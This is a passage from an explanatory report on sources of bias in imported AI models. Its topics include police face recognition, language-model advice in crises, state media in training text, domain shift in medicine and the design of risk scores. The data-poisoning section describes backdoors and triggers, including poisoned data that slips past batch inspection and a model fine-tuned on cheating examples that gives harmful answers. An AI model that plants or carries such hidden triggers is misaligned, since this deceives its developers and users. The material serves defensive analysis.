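False positives mostly affect people whose custody photographs are in the database, not the person in the submitted picture. The people the software wrongly suggests usually belong to the same group as the suspect, so who is affected also depends on whom the police search for. At a threshold of 0.70, with equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37 per cent of the wrong top suggestions. When the National Physical Laboratory reweighted the searches to match arrest figures, in which Black women are rare, their share fell to 9 per cent. It concluded that the mix of searches can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does. The laboratory did not examine Cognitec's training data, so its test shows that the product is biased but not why.

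Police chiefs had known of the problem since September 2024, according to internal documents reported in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The chiefs' national council raised the match threshold enough to greatly reduce the bias, and the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the change a month later. In laboratory tests on volunteers' photographs, even the strictest threshold lost only 8 per cent of correct matches. Pictures from real investigations are often worse, which would lower the scores of true matches too. Some of the lost leads must have been false, but no published figures show how many.

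The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls the delay disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The Home Office has bought a replacement, which it says has no statistically significant bias. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that police inspectors still found bias in the retrospective system in November 2026. They also found that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, not evidence.

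By November 2025 British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake. In the United States, however, a woman spent six months in jail after a false match, according to McConvey (2026) in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. Her complaint alleges that police in North Dakota treated a face recognition result as sufficient grounds and sought no other evidence. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. Biased training data may have contributed to some of these matches, but neither report shows that it did, and a blurred picture can also produce a false match.

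The same errors create a security risk where face recognition controls access to a building or a phone, because a false positive lets in an impostor. If false positives are a hundred times as common in one group as in another, a stranger from the first group is much more likely to pass as another member of that group.

### Advice in a foreign policy crisis

A government that asks a language model for advice has no list of correct answers to check the advice against. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, worked with the company Scale AI to find out which options models tend to recommend. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, wrote 400 multiple-choice scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a state has declared a border treaty void, and the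 model must advise it either to accept the existing border or to send troops into the disputed area. The researchers produced 66,473 questions by inserting different countries into the scenarios.

Jensen and colleagues put these questions to Llama 3.1 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters), GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mixtral 8x22B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Chinese model Qwen2 72B. CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* website reports that Claude chose force about 17 per cent of the time in escalation scenarios with two options, against about 45 per cent for the smaller Llama. Both advised force more often for France and Britain than for the other countries shown. Across all seven models, Jensen and colleagues found that the advice was often less aggressive for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

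Those models are now old. *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, which CSIS published shortly before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, reports a follow-up study of seven American and Chinese models in nuclear crises. DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10 per cent of the time. DeepSeek and Qwen threatened to use them about 20 per cent of the time, more often than any other model, and were also the most likely to advise states to acquire them. For conventional conflicts, the article repeats the earlier figures, in which Qwen2 escalated almost 45 per cent of the time and the American models Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so about as often. The contrast between Chinese and American models therefore comes from the nuclear scenarios.

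CSIS attributes the pattern partly to training data. The 2026 article mentions "large volumes of unclassified and noisy data", and Jensen and colleagues write that models reflect both their data and the settings their developers choose. This is plausible, because English-language text contains many accounts of American, British and French military action, and a model could learn from them that those countries tend to use force. But the benchmark can't show whether data, size or post-training matters, because it compares finished products that differ in all three.

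One comparison in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues suggests that training data doesn't fully explain why some models are more escalatory than others. Meta trained the two Llama models on much the same text, yet Jensen and colleagues name only the smaller one among the three most escalatory. For an importer, the benchmark is evidence that the choice of model changes the advice, at least in multiple-choice questions, but the cause is still a guess. A proper test would be to train the same model on different texts and compare the answers.

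### State media in training text

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight et al., 2026) reports six studies of whether governments that control the press also influence language models. One study compared models' answers in the languages of 37 countries (Princeton SPIA, 2026) and found that they were more favourable to the government where the media were less free.

Countries with censored media differ from others in many ways, so this correlation does not establish the cause. The researchers therefore looked more closely at China. They found that a large open training dataset, which other people had compiled from the web, contained news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. When they trained an open-weight model further on state-coordinated media, it gave more positive answers about China's leaders and political institutions. Finally, they asked commercial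 models the same questions in Chinese and in English, and the answers in Chinese were more positive.

The additional training is the strongest part of the evidence because the researchers changed the data themselves and saw the answers change. It shows that such text can shift a model, but not how much of a commercial chatbot's slant comes from it, since companies keep their training data secret and also shape political answers in post-training. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* acknowledges that no single study proves its claim, which rests on all of the studies together. Its account of cause is still better supported than the one CSIS offers for its crisis results.

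The slant depends on the language of the question, so a ministry that tests a chatbot in English may approve it and then expose its citizens to different answers in their own language. Buying from a company in a democracy doesn't remove the problem, because American companies also train on text from countries without a free press. When companies build other models on a slanted one, the slant may carry over.

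### Learned in training or found by search

Many chatbots also search the web before they answer. The retrieved text is added to the model's input for that one answer and does not change the model's parameters. If a chatbot repeats a state newspaper's claim because it retrieved the article, the cause may be the search engine's ranking or a lack of other coverage rather than biased training data.

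An importer can often tell whether a slant comes from live search by switching search off and asking the same question several times. If the slant remains, it comes from the model or its instructions. Blocking an unreliable site ends its influence through search at once, but whatever the model learned from that site stays in its parameters until somebody retrains it. The experiment by Waight and colleagues covers only training and does not measure how often state media reach users through live search.

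Anyone who wants to influence a chatbot could place material where its searches will find it or in its training data. Material found by search can take effect within hours, but it affects only answers to related questions, and anyone who opens the retrieved pages can see it. Material in training data takes months to reach a released model, and the user then has no source to inspect.

### Data poisoning

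Data poisoning is data bias that somebody causes on purpose. An adversary who can add material to a training set can create any of the faults described above, for example by flooding a subject with one opinion or by mislabeling one kind of case. An importer of the finished model inherits those faults. An importer that fine-tunes a model on data bought from a contractor or collected from the web may also introduce poisoned data itself.

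The most troublesome form is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. A model with a backdoor can pass every ordinary test. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create one in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean data was in the training set.

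Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that biased data can go undetected even when developers inspect each batch, or train a small trial model on it and look for anything odd. They fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model had written the lists under an instruction to answer only in German, and every request for a list included the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model still answered in English. The researchers then added 100,000 harmless lists, written without that instruction for users with other names or none. A model fine-tuned on the combined lists answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

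The researchers' explanation is the contrast between poisoned and clean examples. In the poisoned examples, the name and the number task always occur together, so the model can learn to associate the hidden trait with either, and tends to associate it with the task. The trait then doesn't appear in later conversations that don't involve number lists. The clean examples contain the task without the trait, so only the name predicts the trait.

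The same effect appeared in two other experiments. In one, a small network learned to read handwritten digits, and some training images had a white patch and a false label of 7. After training on these images, the network misread about 10 per cent of other digits that had the patch as 7. Adding clean images raised the figure to about 60 per cent. In the other experiment, Qwen3-8B learned from examples of cheating on tasks, each with an instruction that invited cheating. Adding honest examples raised the share of harmful answers to unrelated questions from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent when that instruction was present, but had almost no effect when it was absent.

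A batch of data can look harmless, test as harmless and still do damage when combined with good data. How far this applies to the largest models is unknown. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models on poisoned data they had made themselves, and did not test pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. The effect also depended on the kind of clean data, since the German disappeared when they replaced the harmless number lists with general instructions and answers. But an importer that mixes purchased examples with its own records of the same task would supply the contrast that strengthened the effect.

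### Planted or accidental?

Suppose a ministry finds that an imported chatbot praises a foreign government whenever someone asks about it in that country's language. It would like to know whether somebody arranged this. The outputs alone will seldom tell it. What they can contribute follows from Bayes' rule:

odds of planting after the test = odds before × P(outputs | planted) / P(outputs | accidental)

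If the ministry initially thought an accident was ten times as likely as a plot, the odds of a plot were 1 to 10. A propagandist would produce praise in that language, but the work of Waight and colleagues suggests that ordinary web text does the same. The praise is about equally probable under either explanation, so the odds stay at 1 to 10. A careful adversary would aim for this result by planting a bias that looks like a common accident.

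The motives behind a real bias can also be mixed. A government may control its newspapers to influence its own citizens, with no thought of foreign chatbots. Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses* quotes the researchers, who call the influence so far "indirect and unintentional" but worry that states may start to use it strategically. The chatbots' outputs could look the same before and after such a change.

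If a behaviour appears only with some meaningless phrase, that would be much stronger evidence that someone planted it, because such behaviour rarely arises by accident. But the importer has to find the phrase first. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion possible two-word triggers, and the behaviour may show only on certain subjects. Even finding a trigger is not conclusive. Clarke and colleagues point out that a developer who trains one model on the outputs of several specialised ones could create a triggered behaviour by accident, if one of those models had an unwanted trait and the others did not.

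Evidence of intent usually lies outside the model, in records of who supplied the data, when, and what they changed. The developer may have such records, but importers seldom do, even if they have downloaded the weights. The ministry can still measure the slant and decide whether to accept it. But it can't assume that correcting the slant it found has removed all the bias, because someone who planted one bias may have planted others that the ministry's questions did not cover.

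## Why does a model that works in one place fail in another?

Domain bias can affect even a model trained on accurate, complete data, because the links it learned between inputs and answers may not hold in another hospital, country or computer network. Simple arithmetic can correct some of the resulting errors, but correcting others requires new data from the place of use.

### Three ways a domain can differ

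A model may fail in a new place because its inputs look different there. The health ministry's old X-ray machines produce greyer images than the ones its model learned from, though pneumonia is the same disease in both places. Written records vary too. *Medical AI and Contextual Bias* (Price, 2019) mentions an algorithm that searched medical records for lung cancer patients likely to respond to a targeted drug. It worked well in Washington state but poorly in Kentucky, partly because Kentucky's records used different language.

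The base rate, or how common the thing to be detected is, may differ between the two places. Price gives the example of clopidogrel, a drug that helps prevent heart attacks and strokes. A gene variant that weakens the drug occurs in 10 to 20 per cent of people of European descent but 40 to 77 per cent of Pacific Islanders. In the early clinical studies, 95 per cent of participants were of European descent, so the drug looked more widely effective than it is.

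The same input may also call for a different answer in another place. If a worker asks a chatbot whether an employer can dismiss her without notice, the right answer depends on the country.

Statisticians describe a domain by P(x, y), the probability of meeting input x together with correct answer y. Two formulas split it up:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

If only P(x) changes, the model receives unfamiliar inputs, but the rule linking inputs to answers still holds, so more examples of those inputs should help. If P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same, sick people are more or less common but look the same as before, and the importer can correct the scores with arithmetic. If P(y | x) changes for any other reason, the old answers are wrong and somebody has to supply new ones.

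These changes often occur together. Some laboratories report haemoglobin in grams per litre and others in grams per decilitre, so the same healthy blood is recorded as 130 in one and 13 in the other. When a model moves from the first laboratory to the second, its inputs change, and so does the correct answer for an input of 13.

### Why the same positive result can mean less

Suppose a model detects 90 per cent of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 95 per cent of people who don't (its specificity). A hospital uses it on 10,000 patients, 10 per cent of whom have the disease. A screening programme then uses it on 10,000 members of the public, 1 per cent of whom have it.

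| | Hospital | Screening programme |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 1,000 | 100 |
| True positives (90 per cent of them) | 900 | 90 |
| People without the disease | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| False positives (5 per cent of them) | 450 | 495 |
| All positives | 1,350 | 585 |
| Share of positives that are real | 67 per cent | 15 per cent |

The same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, leads to 1.5 follow-up tests for each real case found at the hospital and 6.5 in the programme. A doctor who learned at the hospital that positive results are usually correct would be wrong about most positive results in the programme.

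The calculation is simpler in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 0.90/0.05 = 18. In the hospital, the odds before the test are 1 to 9, and a positive result raises them to 18/9 = 2, a probability of 67 per cent. In the screening programme, they start at 1 to 99 and rise to 18/99 = 0.18, a probability of 15 per cent.

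Many models give a probability instead of a yes or no. An importer can correct it with this formula:

odds in target = odds in source × (prior odds in target / prior odds in source)

Before the test, the odds of being ill are 1/9 in the hospital and 1/99 in the programme. A score of 67 per cent means odds of 2 in the hospital. Multiplying by (1/99)/(1/9) = 1/11 converts these to odds of 0.18 in the programme, or a 15 per cent chance of being ill. A person in the programme would need a score of about 92 per cent to have an even chance of being ill.

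This correction needs no retraining or access to the model's parameters, but the importer has to know the base rate in the training data. That rate may not match any real hospital, because developers often choose the mix of cases themselves. The scores also have to be accurate probabilities in the source domain, and the model's input data for sick people has to be similar in both places. If the hospital sees advanced disease and the programme sees early disease, sensitivity may fall as well.

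Correcting for a different base rate multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, so it doesn't change how the model ranks patients. If an imported model ranks patients badly in its new setting, a different base rate can't be the whole explanation.

### A British COVID model in Vietnam

Yang, Dung and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, trained models to recognise COVID-19 from vital signs and blood tests taken on arrival at hospital. The training data came from Oxford and covered 114,957 visits from before the pandemic and 701 visits by infected patients. They matched each infected patient with 20 uninfected ones to simulate an infection rate of about 5 per cent. They then tested the models on 72,223 patients at four British hospital groups and 3,431 patients at two Vietnamese hospitals, one in Ho Chi Minh City and one in Hanoi.

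Their main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen infected patient a higher score than a randomly chosen uninfected one. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The British results ranged from about 0.76 to 0.82. The table shows how the best-performing type of model, a neural network, did in Vietnam, and what happened when the researchers used local data.

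| Hospital | British model, unaltered | British model fine-tuned on the hospital's own data | New model trained only on the hospital's own data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho Chi Minh City | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Hanoi | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

The unaltered British model performed close to chance. Fine-tuning recovered more than half of the lost performance in Ho Chi Minh City and about half in Hanoi. At the Ho Chi Minh City hospital, the fine-tuned model did better than one trained only on local data, but at the Hanoi hospital the two did equally well.

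Yang and colleagues had set the model's threshold to detect 85 per cent of infected patients. In Ho Chi Minh City it detected 91 per cent, but it also flagged 86 per cent of uninfected patients. About 76 per cent of its positives were still correct, because almost 75 per cent of the patients there had COVID-19. A hospital that checked only the 76 per cent figure might have been satisfied, even though flagging every patient would have produced almost the same figure.

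The base rate was very different from the British range of 4 to 12 per cent, but that difference cannot explain the poor ranking. Yang and colleagues point to the kind of patient. The Vietnamese hospitals specialise in infectious diseases, and the data came from their intensive care units. COVID-19 is much harder to tell from bacterial pneumonia than from a broken leg, which is the sort of case an ordinary emergency department also sees. The hospitals therefore differed in type as well as country, and the same model might also have struggled in a British infectious disease ward.

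Differences in the records may have added to the problem. The lowest haemoglobin value in the Vietnamese data was 11 grams per litre, which is barely compatible with life. Yang and colleagues suspect that somebody recorded the value in grams per decilitre or mistyped it, and they left such values in because data from a working hospital would contain them too. They also filled in blood tests that the Vietnamese hospitals had not recorded with values from similar British patients, but this raised the unaltered model's AUROC by only about 0.01 at each hospital.

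### A sepsis model that failed without leaving the country

A model can fail even within the country where it was developed. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, gave hospitals a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They found an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients.

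The gap probably had causes besides the domain. Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently, so part of it may come from what the developers chose to predict. Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. The old figures are a poor guide to the current version, but hundreds of hospitals had adopted the earlier one before anyone outside the company published a large test.

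### Resetting the threshold for tuberculosis

Software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays gives each image a score, and people who score above a threshold have their sputum tested. The Stop TB Partnership, an international body that campaigns against the disease, warns in its guidance that no single threshold gives the same results across products, software versions and uses. A score of 30 from one product does not mean the same chance of tuberculosis as a score of 30 from another. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* compared 12 products on 774 South Africans and found that suitable thresholds varied notably between products and even between versions of the same product. An importer who installs an update may therefore need to set the threshold again.

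The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends setting the threshold for computer-aided tuberculosis (TB) detection locally. A full study takes time and research staff, so *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less of both. Médecins Sans Frontières used the Dutch product CAD4TB in Tondo, a poor, crowded district of Manila, where the charity offered X-rays from a truck to anyone aged 15 or over.

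Before switching the software on, the team ran it on 641 X-rays that radiologists had already read. The radiologists had referred 35 per cent of those people for a sputum test, and the software would have referred the same share at a threshold of about 27. The team started at 25 to miss fewer cases. The laboratory could handle only 30 referrals a day, out of up to 87 people screened, and after two weeks the software was referring too many. The team raised the threshold to 28, and eight months later to 32.

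With a threshold of 28, the team referred 326 of every 1,000 people on the basis of their scores and found 49 cases. With a threshold of 32, it referred 247 and found 42. If the people screened in the two periods were alike, the higher threshold avoided 79 referrals per 1,000 people but missed 7 more cases. The best threshold therefore depends partly on what else the laboratory could do with its time, so no developer in another country could have built it into the software.

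Matching the radiologists' referral rate does not show that the software picks the right people. The team also did not test people who had low scores and no symptoms, so nobody knows how many cases the software missed. A single threshold also cannot suit everyone. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that the software misses some tuberculosis in people with HIV, whose disease may be less visible on an X-ray. The software also raises more false alarms for people who have had tuberculosis before.

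### When good advice becomes bad advice

Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that a model trained on flawless care in a rich hospital can still give bad advice in a poor one. He calls this contextual bias. American developers tend to train medical models at leading hospitals because these have the best records. The hospitals' names also help to sell a product, and data from respected doctors may make it easier to win approval from regulators, payment from insurers and protection from lawsuits.

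He separates diagnosis from treatment. Whether a patient is bleeding inside the skull does not depend on whether she is in Boston or rural Nigeria, though the bleeding may be harder for a model to detect in one place than in the other. The best treatment, however, depends on who is available to carry it out.

One of his examples is a surgeon who begins a routine removal of an inflamed gallbladder and sees signs of cancer. A highly skilled surgeon with the right instruments should often remove the cancer at once, which gives the patient the best chance. A less experienced surgeon could tear the gallbladder and spread the cancer through the abdomen, so it is often safer to stop and send the patient elsewhere. A model trained only on the work of excellent surgeons could easily recommend that both surgeons remove the cancer immediately.

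Price also discusses strong chemotherapy, and some invented numbers show how his argument works. Suppose that, leaving side effects aside, a strong drug would save 60 of every 100 patients and a mild drug 50. At a cancer centre with specialist nurses, the strong drug's side effects kill 2 of those 60, so 58 survive. At a small hospital that can't monitor patients closely, they kill 15, so only 45 survive. The strong drug is therefore better than the mild one only at the centre.

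A model trained at the centre would correctly learn to recommend the strong drug. But every patient in the centre's records had specialist nurses, so the data don't show what happens without them. Adding the new hospital's lack of such nurses as an input would not help if the training data included no cases in which their absence mattered.

Some mismatches are easy to notice. If a model recommends a machine the hospital doesn't own, the staff will ignore the advice. Price worries more about treatments the hospital can provide, but not safely, because the advice looks reasonable and the extra deaths may not stand out.

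Medicine has always had this problem. Doctors train in big hospitals and then work in small ones, and drug companies test their products on unrepresentative patients. Price agrees but thinks AI makes the problem harder to see, because people expect a model to tailor its advice to the circumstances, which it can't do without data from different settings, and they usually can't inspect its reasoning. In 2019 he admitted that he could not point to a case where this had happened, since models that recommended treatments were still rare. He also warned against withholding imperfect tools from patients who would otherwise get little care.

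### Adapting a language model in Nairobi

A mild version of the problem appeared when Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. While an officer types up a visit, the tool sends the notes to the model and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means a possible danger, and the officer must read the warning before continuing but still makes the decision.

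In early testing, the model raised too many red alerts about missing details of a patient's history. The requests were not unreasonable, but meeting all of them would have required a very different way of working. Penda also used staff feedback to stop the tool from asking for tests the clinics could not perform. It made these changes through written instructions, without changing the model's parameters. The instructions described the clinics, summarised the relevant guidelines and gave examples of what should count as green, yellow or red.

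*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given the tool to about half of the officers there. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. Officers who had it made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. The benefit grew after the first month, when Penda began coaching officers who left red alerts unresolved.

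OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The ratings measured the quality of records more directly than patients' health. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 per cent of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), looked more closely at patients' health, following 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2 per cent of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the rest. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate slightly favoured the tool but was not statistically significant. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool to one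 more.

The officers with the tool did write better notes, and experts more often judged their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. The experts also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice behind red alerts and rated 92 per cent as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and about 4 per cent as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The trial found no serious harm from the tool, though it was too small to rule out rare harms.

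These studies are good evidence that a foreign model can give mostly sound advice in Kenyan primary care, but weak evidence that the advice improves patients' recovery. They do not show how much the local adaptation mattered, because both compared the adapted tool with no tool. A third group of officers using GPT-4o without Penda's instructions would have shown its effect. Penda also had electronic records, regular audits and staff who could rewrite the instructions, which a rural public clinic may lack.

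### Should a model have to work everywhere?

Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, thinks hospitals are often wrong to demand a model that works at every site. In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), he separates predictions about biology from predictions about how hospitals operate. A model that estimates the risk of heart disease from physical measurements should work for everyone. But whether a patient is readmitted within a month depends on local practices, such as how early doctors send people home. Shah says he would be suspicious of a readmission model that worked equally well in Palo Alto and Mumbai.

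He proposes that hospitals share "recipes", the steps and software for training and testing a model, and that each hospital then build its own model. Insisting on one model for all sites can produce mediocre predictions everywhere. Vendors have a reason to resist his proposal, because training a model once and selling it ten times is more profitable.

The Vietnamese results partly support him, since models trained only on local patients clearly beat the unaltered British model at both hospitals. But they also show that biology is a less reliable guide than he suggests, because the COVID-19 model used only vital signs and blood tests and still failed. An infection may affect the body the same way in Oxford and Hanoi, but the model had to distinguish infected patients from the hospital's other patients, and who those other patients are depends on how the health system sorts people.

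A method is also of little use without the data to apply it. The two Vietnamese hospitals had test results for more than 1,600 patients each, as well as a research team from Oxford. A small clinic may have a few dozen relevant cases, which may be too few even to test an imported model, let alone train a new one. Adjusting a threshold or writing better instructions is more realistic for such a clinic.

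### Do Western safety tests hold in Africa?

Safety tests can also be tied to a domain. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) argues that most such tests assume Western conditions and may miss severe harms elsewhere. It describes a "portability trap", in which a solution that works in one society misleads or harms people in another. The paper applies this idea to the most capable general models and to harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or a loss of 5 per cent of a country's annual output.

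One way to analyse risk is to divide it into a hazard (the source of danger), a vulnerability (the weakness that lets it cause harm) and exposure (the point where the two meet). The model, and so the hazard, can be identical in London and Lagos while the vulnerability and exposure differ. Only 40 per cent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and the region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, against the 4.45 that the WHO considers necessary for universal care. Where nobody has time to check the model's recommendations, an error that a well-staffed hospital would catch could spread further. A failure in one service can also bring down others that depend on it.

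The same loss also does more damage to a small economy. Some leading AI companies define a catastrophe as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ireri and colleagues calculate that a loss of 200 billion dollars would be about 6 per cent of Britain's annual output and 150 per cent of Kenya's. A company could therefore classify an event as less than catastrophic even though it would ruin most African countries.

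Their historical comparison is the WHO's malaria eradication campaign, which began in 1955. The campaign used much the same method everywhere. It succeeded in many regions but failed in much of Africa, where weak public health systems could not support it.

The argument is persuasive about consequences but weaker about the models themselves. If a test shows that a model can help someone write a computer virus, the model has that ability wherever it is used, and there is little reason to measure it again in Nairobi. Ireri and colleagues accept something similar for misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. They expect African conditions to expose failures that could happen anywhere, more than to create new kinds of failure. Safeguards can also be weaker in languages with little training data. But their case rests on reasoning and on facts about infrastructure.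 It would be stronger if they took a model that had passed a Western test, ran an African version of the same test, and showed that the model failed.

### Malware and intrusion detectors

Companies and governments also import models that detect malicious software or network intruders. These models are especially sensitive to the base rate, because attacks are rare compared with ordinary activity. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of malicious connections and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. In a test where half the connections are malicious, 99 per cent of its alarms are real. On a network where 10 in every million connections are malicious, it raises about 10,000 alarms per million connections. Only about 10 of those are real, so the security staff would soon stop reading the alarms.

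*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019) showed that this problem had inflated published results for Android malware detectors. Researchers had often tested detectors on collections with far too much malware, or trained them on apps newer than the test apps, which is impossible in real use. In tests on about 129,000 apps, with a realistic share of malware and only older apps used for training, well-known detectors did much worse, and their performance declined further as the test apps became newer.

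A detector can also fail badly when it is moved from one network to another. Cantone, Marrocco and Bria (2024), in *On the Cross-Dataset Generalization of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, trained models on public collections of network traffic. The models were almost perfect on test traffic from the same collection but mostly did no better than chance on traffic from a different one. Such collections come from laboratory networks with simulated attacks, so a model may learn quirks of the laboratory unrelated to attacks. Commercial products trained on more varied traffic may perform better on new networks.

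Attackers change their methods to avoid detectors, so part of the difference between the source and target domains is deliberate. An attacker who knows that a government bought its detector abroad can choose techniques that are rare in the developer's country, or disguise an attack as traffic from a local payment app that the model has never seen. If the product is on general sale, the attacker can also buy a copy and try variations in private until one gets through. Local attackers may therefore have learned to avoid a detector that performed well in the importer's own tests last year.

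## Which biases come from the design of the algorithm?

A model can be biased even when its training data are accurate and people use it in the setting the developer intended. The bias can come from the developer's choices about what the model predicts, how to penalise its mistakes, where to set the decision threshold and how small to make the finished model. With a language model, the developer also chooses how to split text into units and which answers to reward. Importers inherit these choices but learn about few of them.

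### Health costs as a proxy for health

The best-documented case is the American risk score that gave Black patients the same scores as healthier white patients. Health systems bought the algorithm to find patients with complex needs and offer them dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined the algorithm using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. They could see its inputs, objective and scores, which is unusual for a commercial product, and could check what happened to the patients afterwards.

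The software automatically selected patients whose scores were at or above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of the people selected. The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients near the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the people selected to 46.5 per cent.

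The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost the following year. It did not use race as an input, and it predicted cost well. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, largely because they received less care. Accurate predictions of cost would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

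To see how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients and inputs, changing only what each model predicted. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each model rated as highest risk.

| What the model predicts | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1 per cent | 16.5 per cent | 10.5 per cent |
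| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0 per cent | 14.2 per cent | 13.0 per cent |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7 per cent | 12.1 per cent | 14.8 per cent |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share. But it was worse at finding expensive patients, so a hospital that mainly wanted to save money might still prefer to predict cost. The supplier repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. Predicting a mixture of cost and health cut that excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. This change required no new patients or learning method, but a hospital that had only bought the scores could not have made it alone.

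### Rewarding the average

As with the mostly European set of faces, minimising the average penalty favours whatever works for the majority. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2025) illustrates this with k-means, a standard method that sorts cases into k groups by placing k centres as close as possible to the cases as a whole. Suppose a ministry uses a simple version to place two clinics along a road with three villages: 500 households at kilometre 0, 500 at kilometre 10 and 20 at kilometre 30. Total travel is shortest with a clinic in each large village. The 20 remote households then travel 20 kilometres each, or 400 in total, and nobody else travels. Moving one clinic to the small village would raise the total to 5,000 kilometres.

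The map is accurate and includes everyone, so better data would not help the remote households, but a different objective would. The ministry could minimise the average distance for whichever group is worst off, counting the remote village as one group and the two large villages as another. This would put a clinic in or near the remote village and leave people in the large villages travelling 5 kilometres on average. With a clinic in the remote village, the average trip over all 1,020 households would rise from 0.4 to 4.9 kilometres. Whether this is an improvement is debatable, because it depends on how to weigh one group's convenience against the other's, which data cannot settle.

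Stinson gives the real example of the British school-leaving exams cancelled in 2020 because of COVID-19. An algorithm adjusted the grades teachers gave to bring them into line with earlier years' results. The data included every school's record, but the model tied each school's grades so closely to its record that a pupil could not get a top grade if nobody at the school had ever had one. Pupils at fee-paying schools gained on average, and those at state schools in poor areas lost.

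Developers often try to repair such problems by adding a fairness requirement to the objective. Black, Naidu and colleagues argue in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* that this often means enforcing an arbitrary measure of fairness. They prefer to examine all the choices made in building a model to find the one that caused the problem.

### One threshold for two groups

A threshold can produce unequal errors even if a positive result means the same thing in every group. Suppose a bank uses a model to flag customers who are likely to default on a loan. The bank has two groups of 1,000 customers, and 500 people in group A and 200 in group B would default. In both groups, the model flags 70 per cent of the people who would default, and 70 per cent of the people it flags would default.

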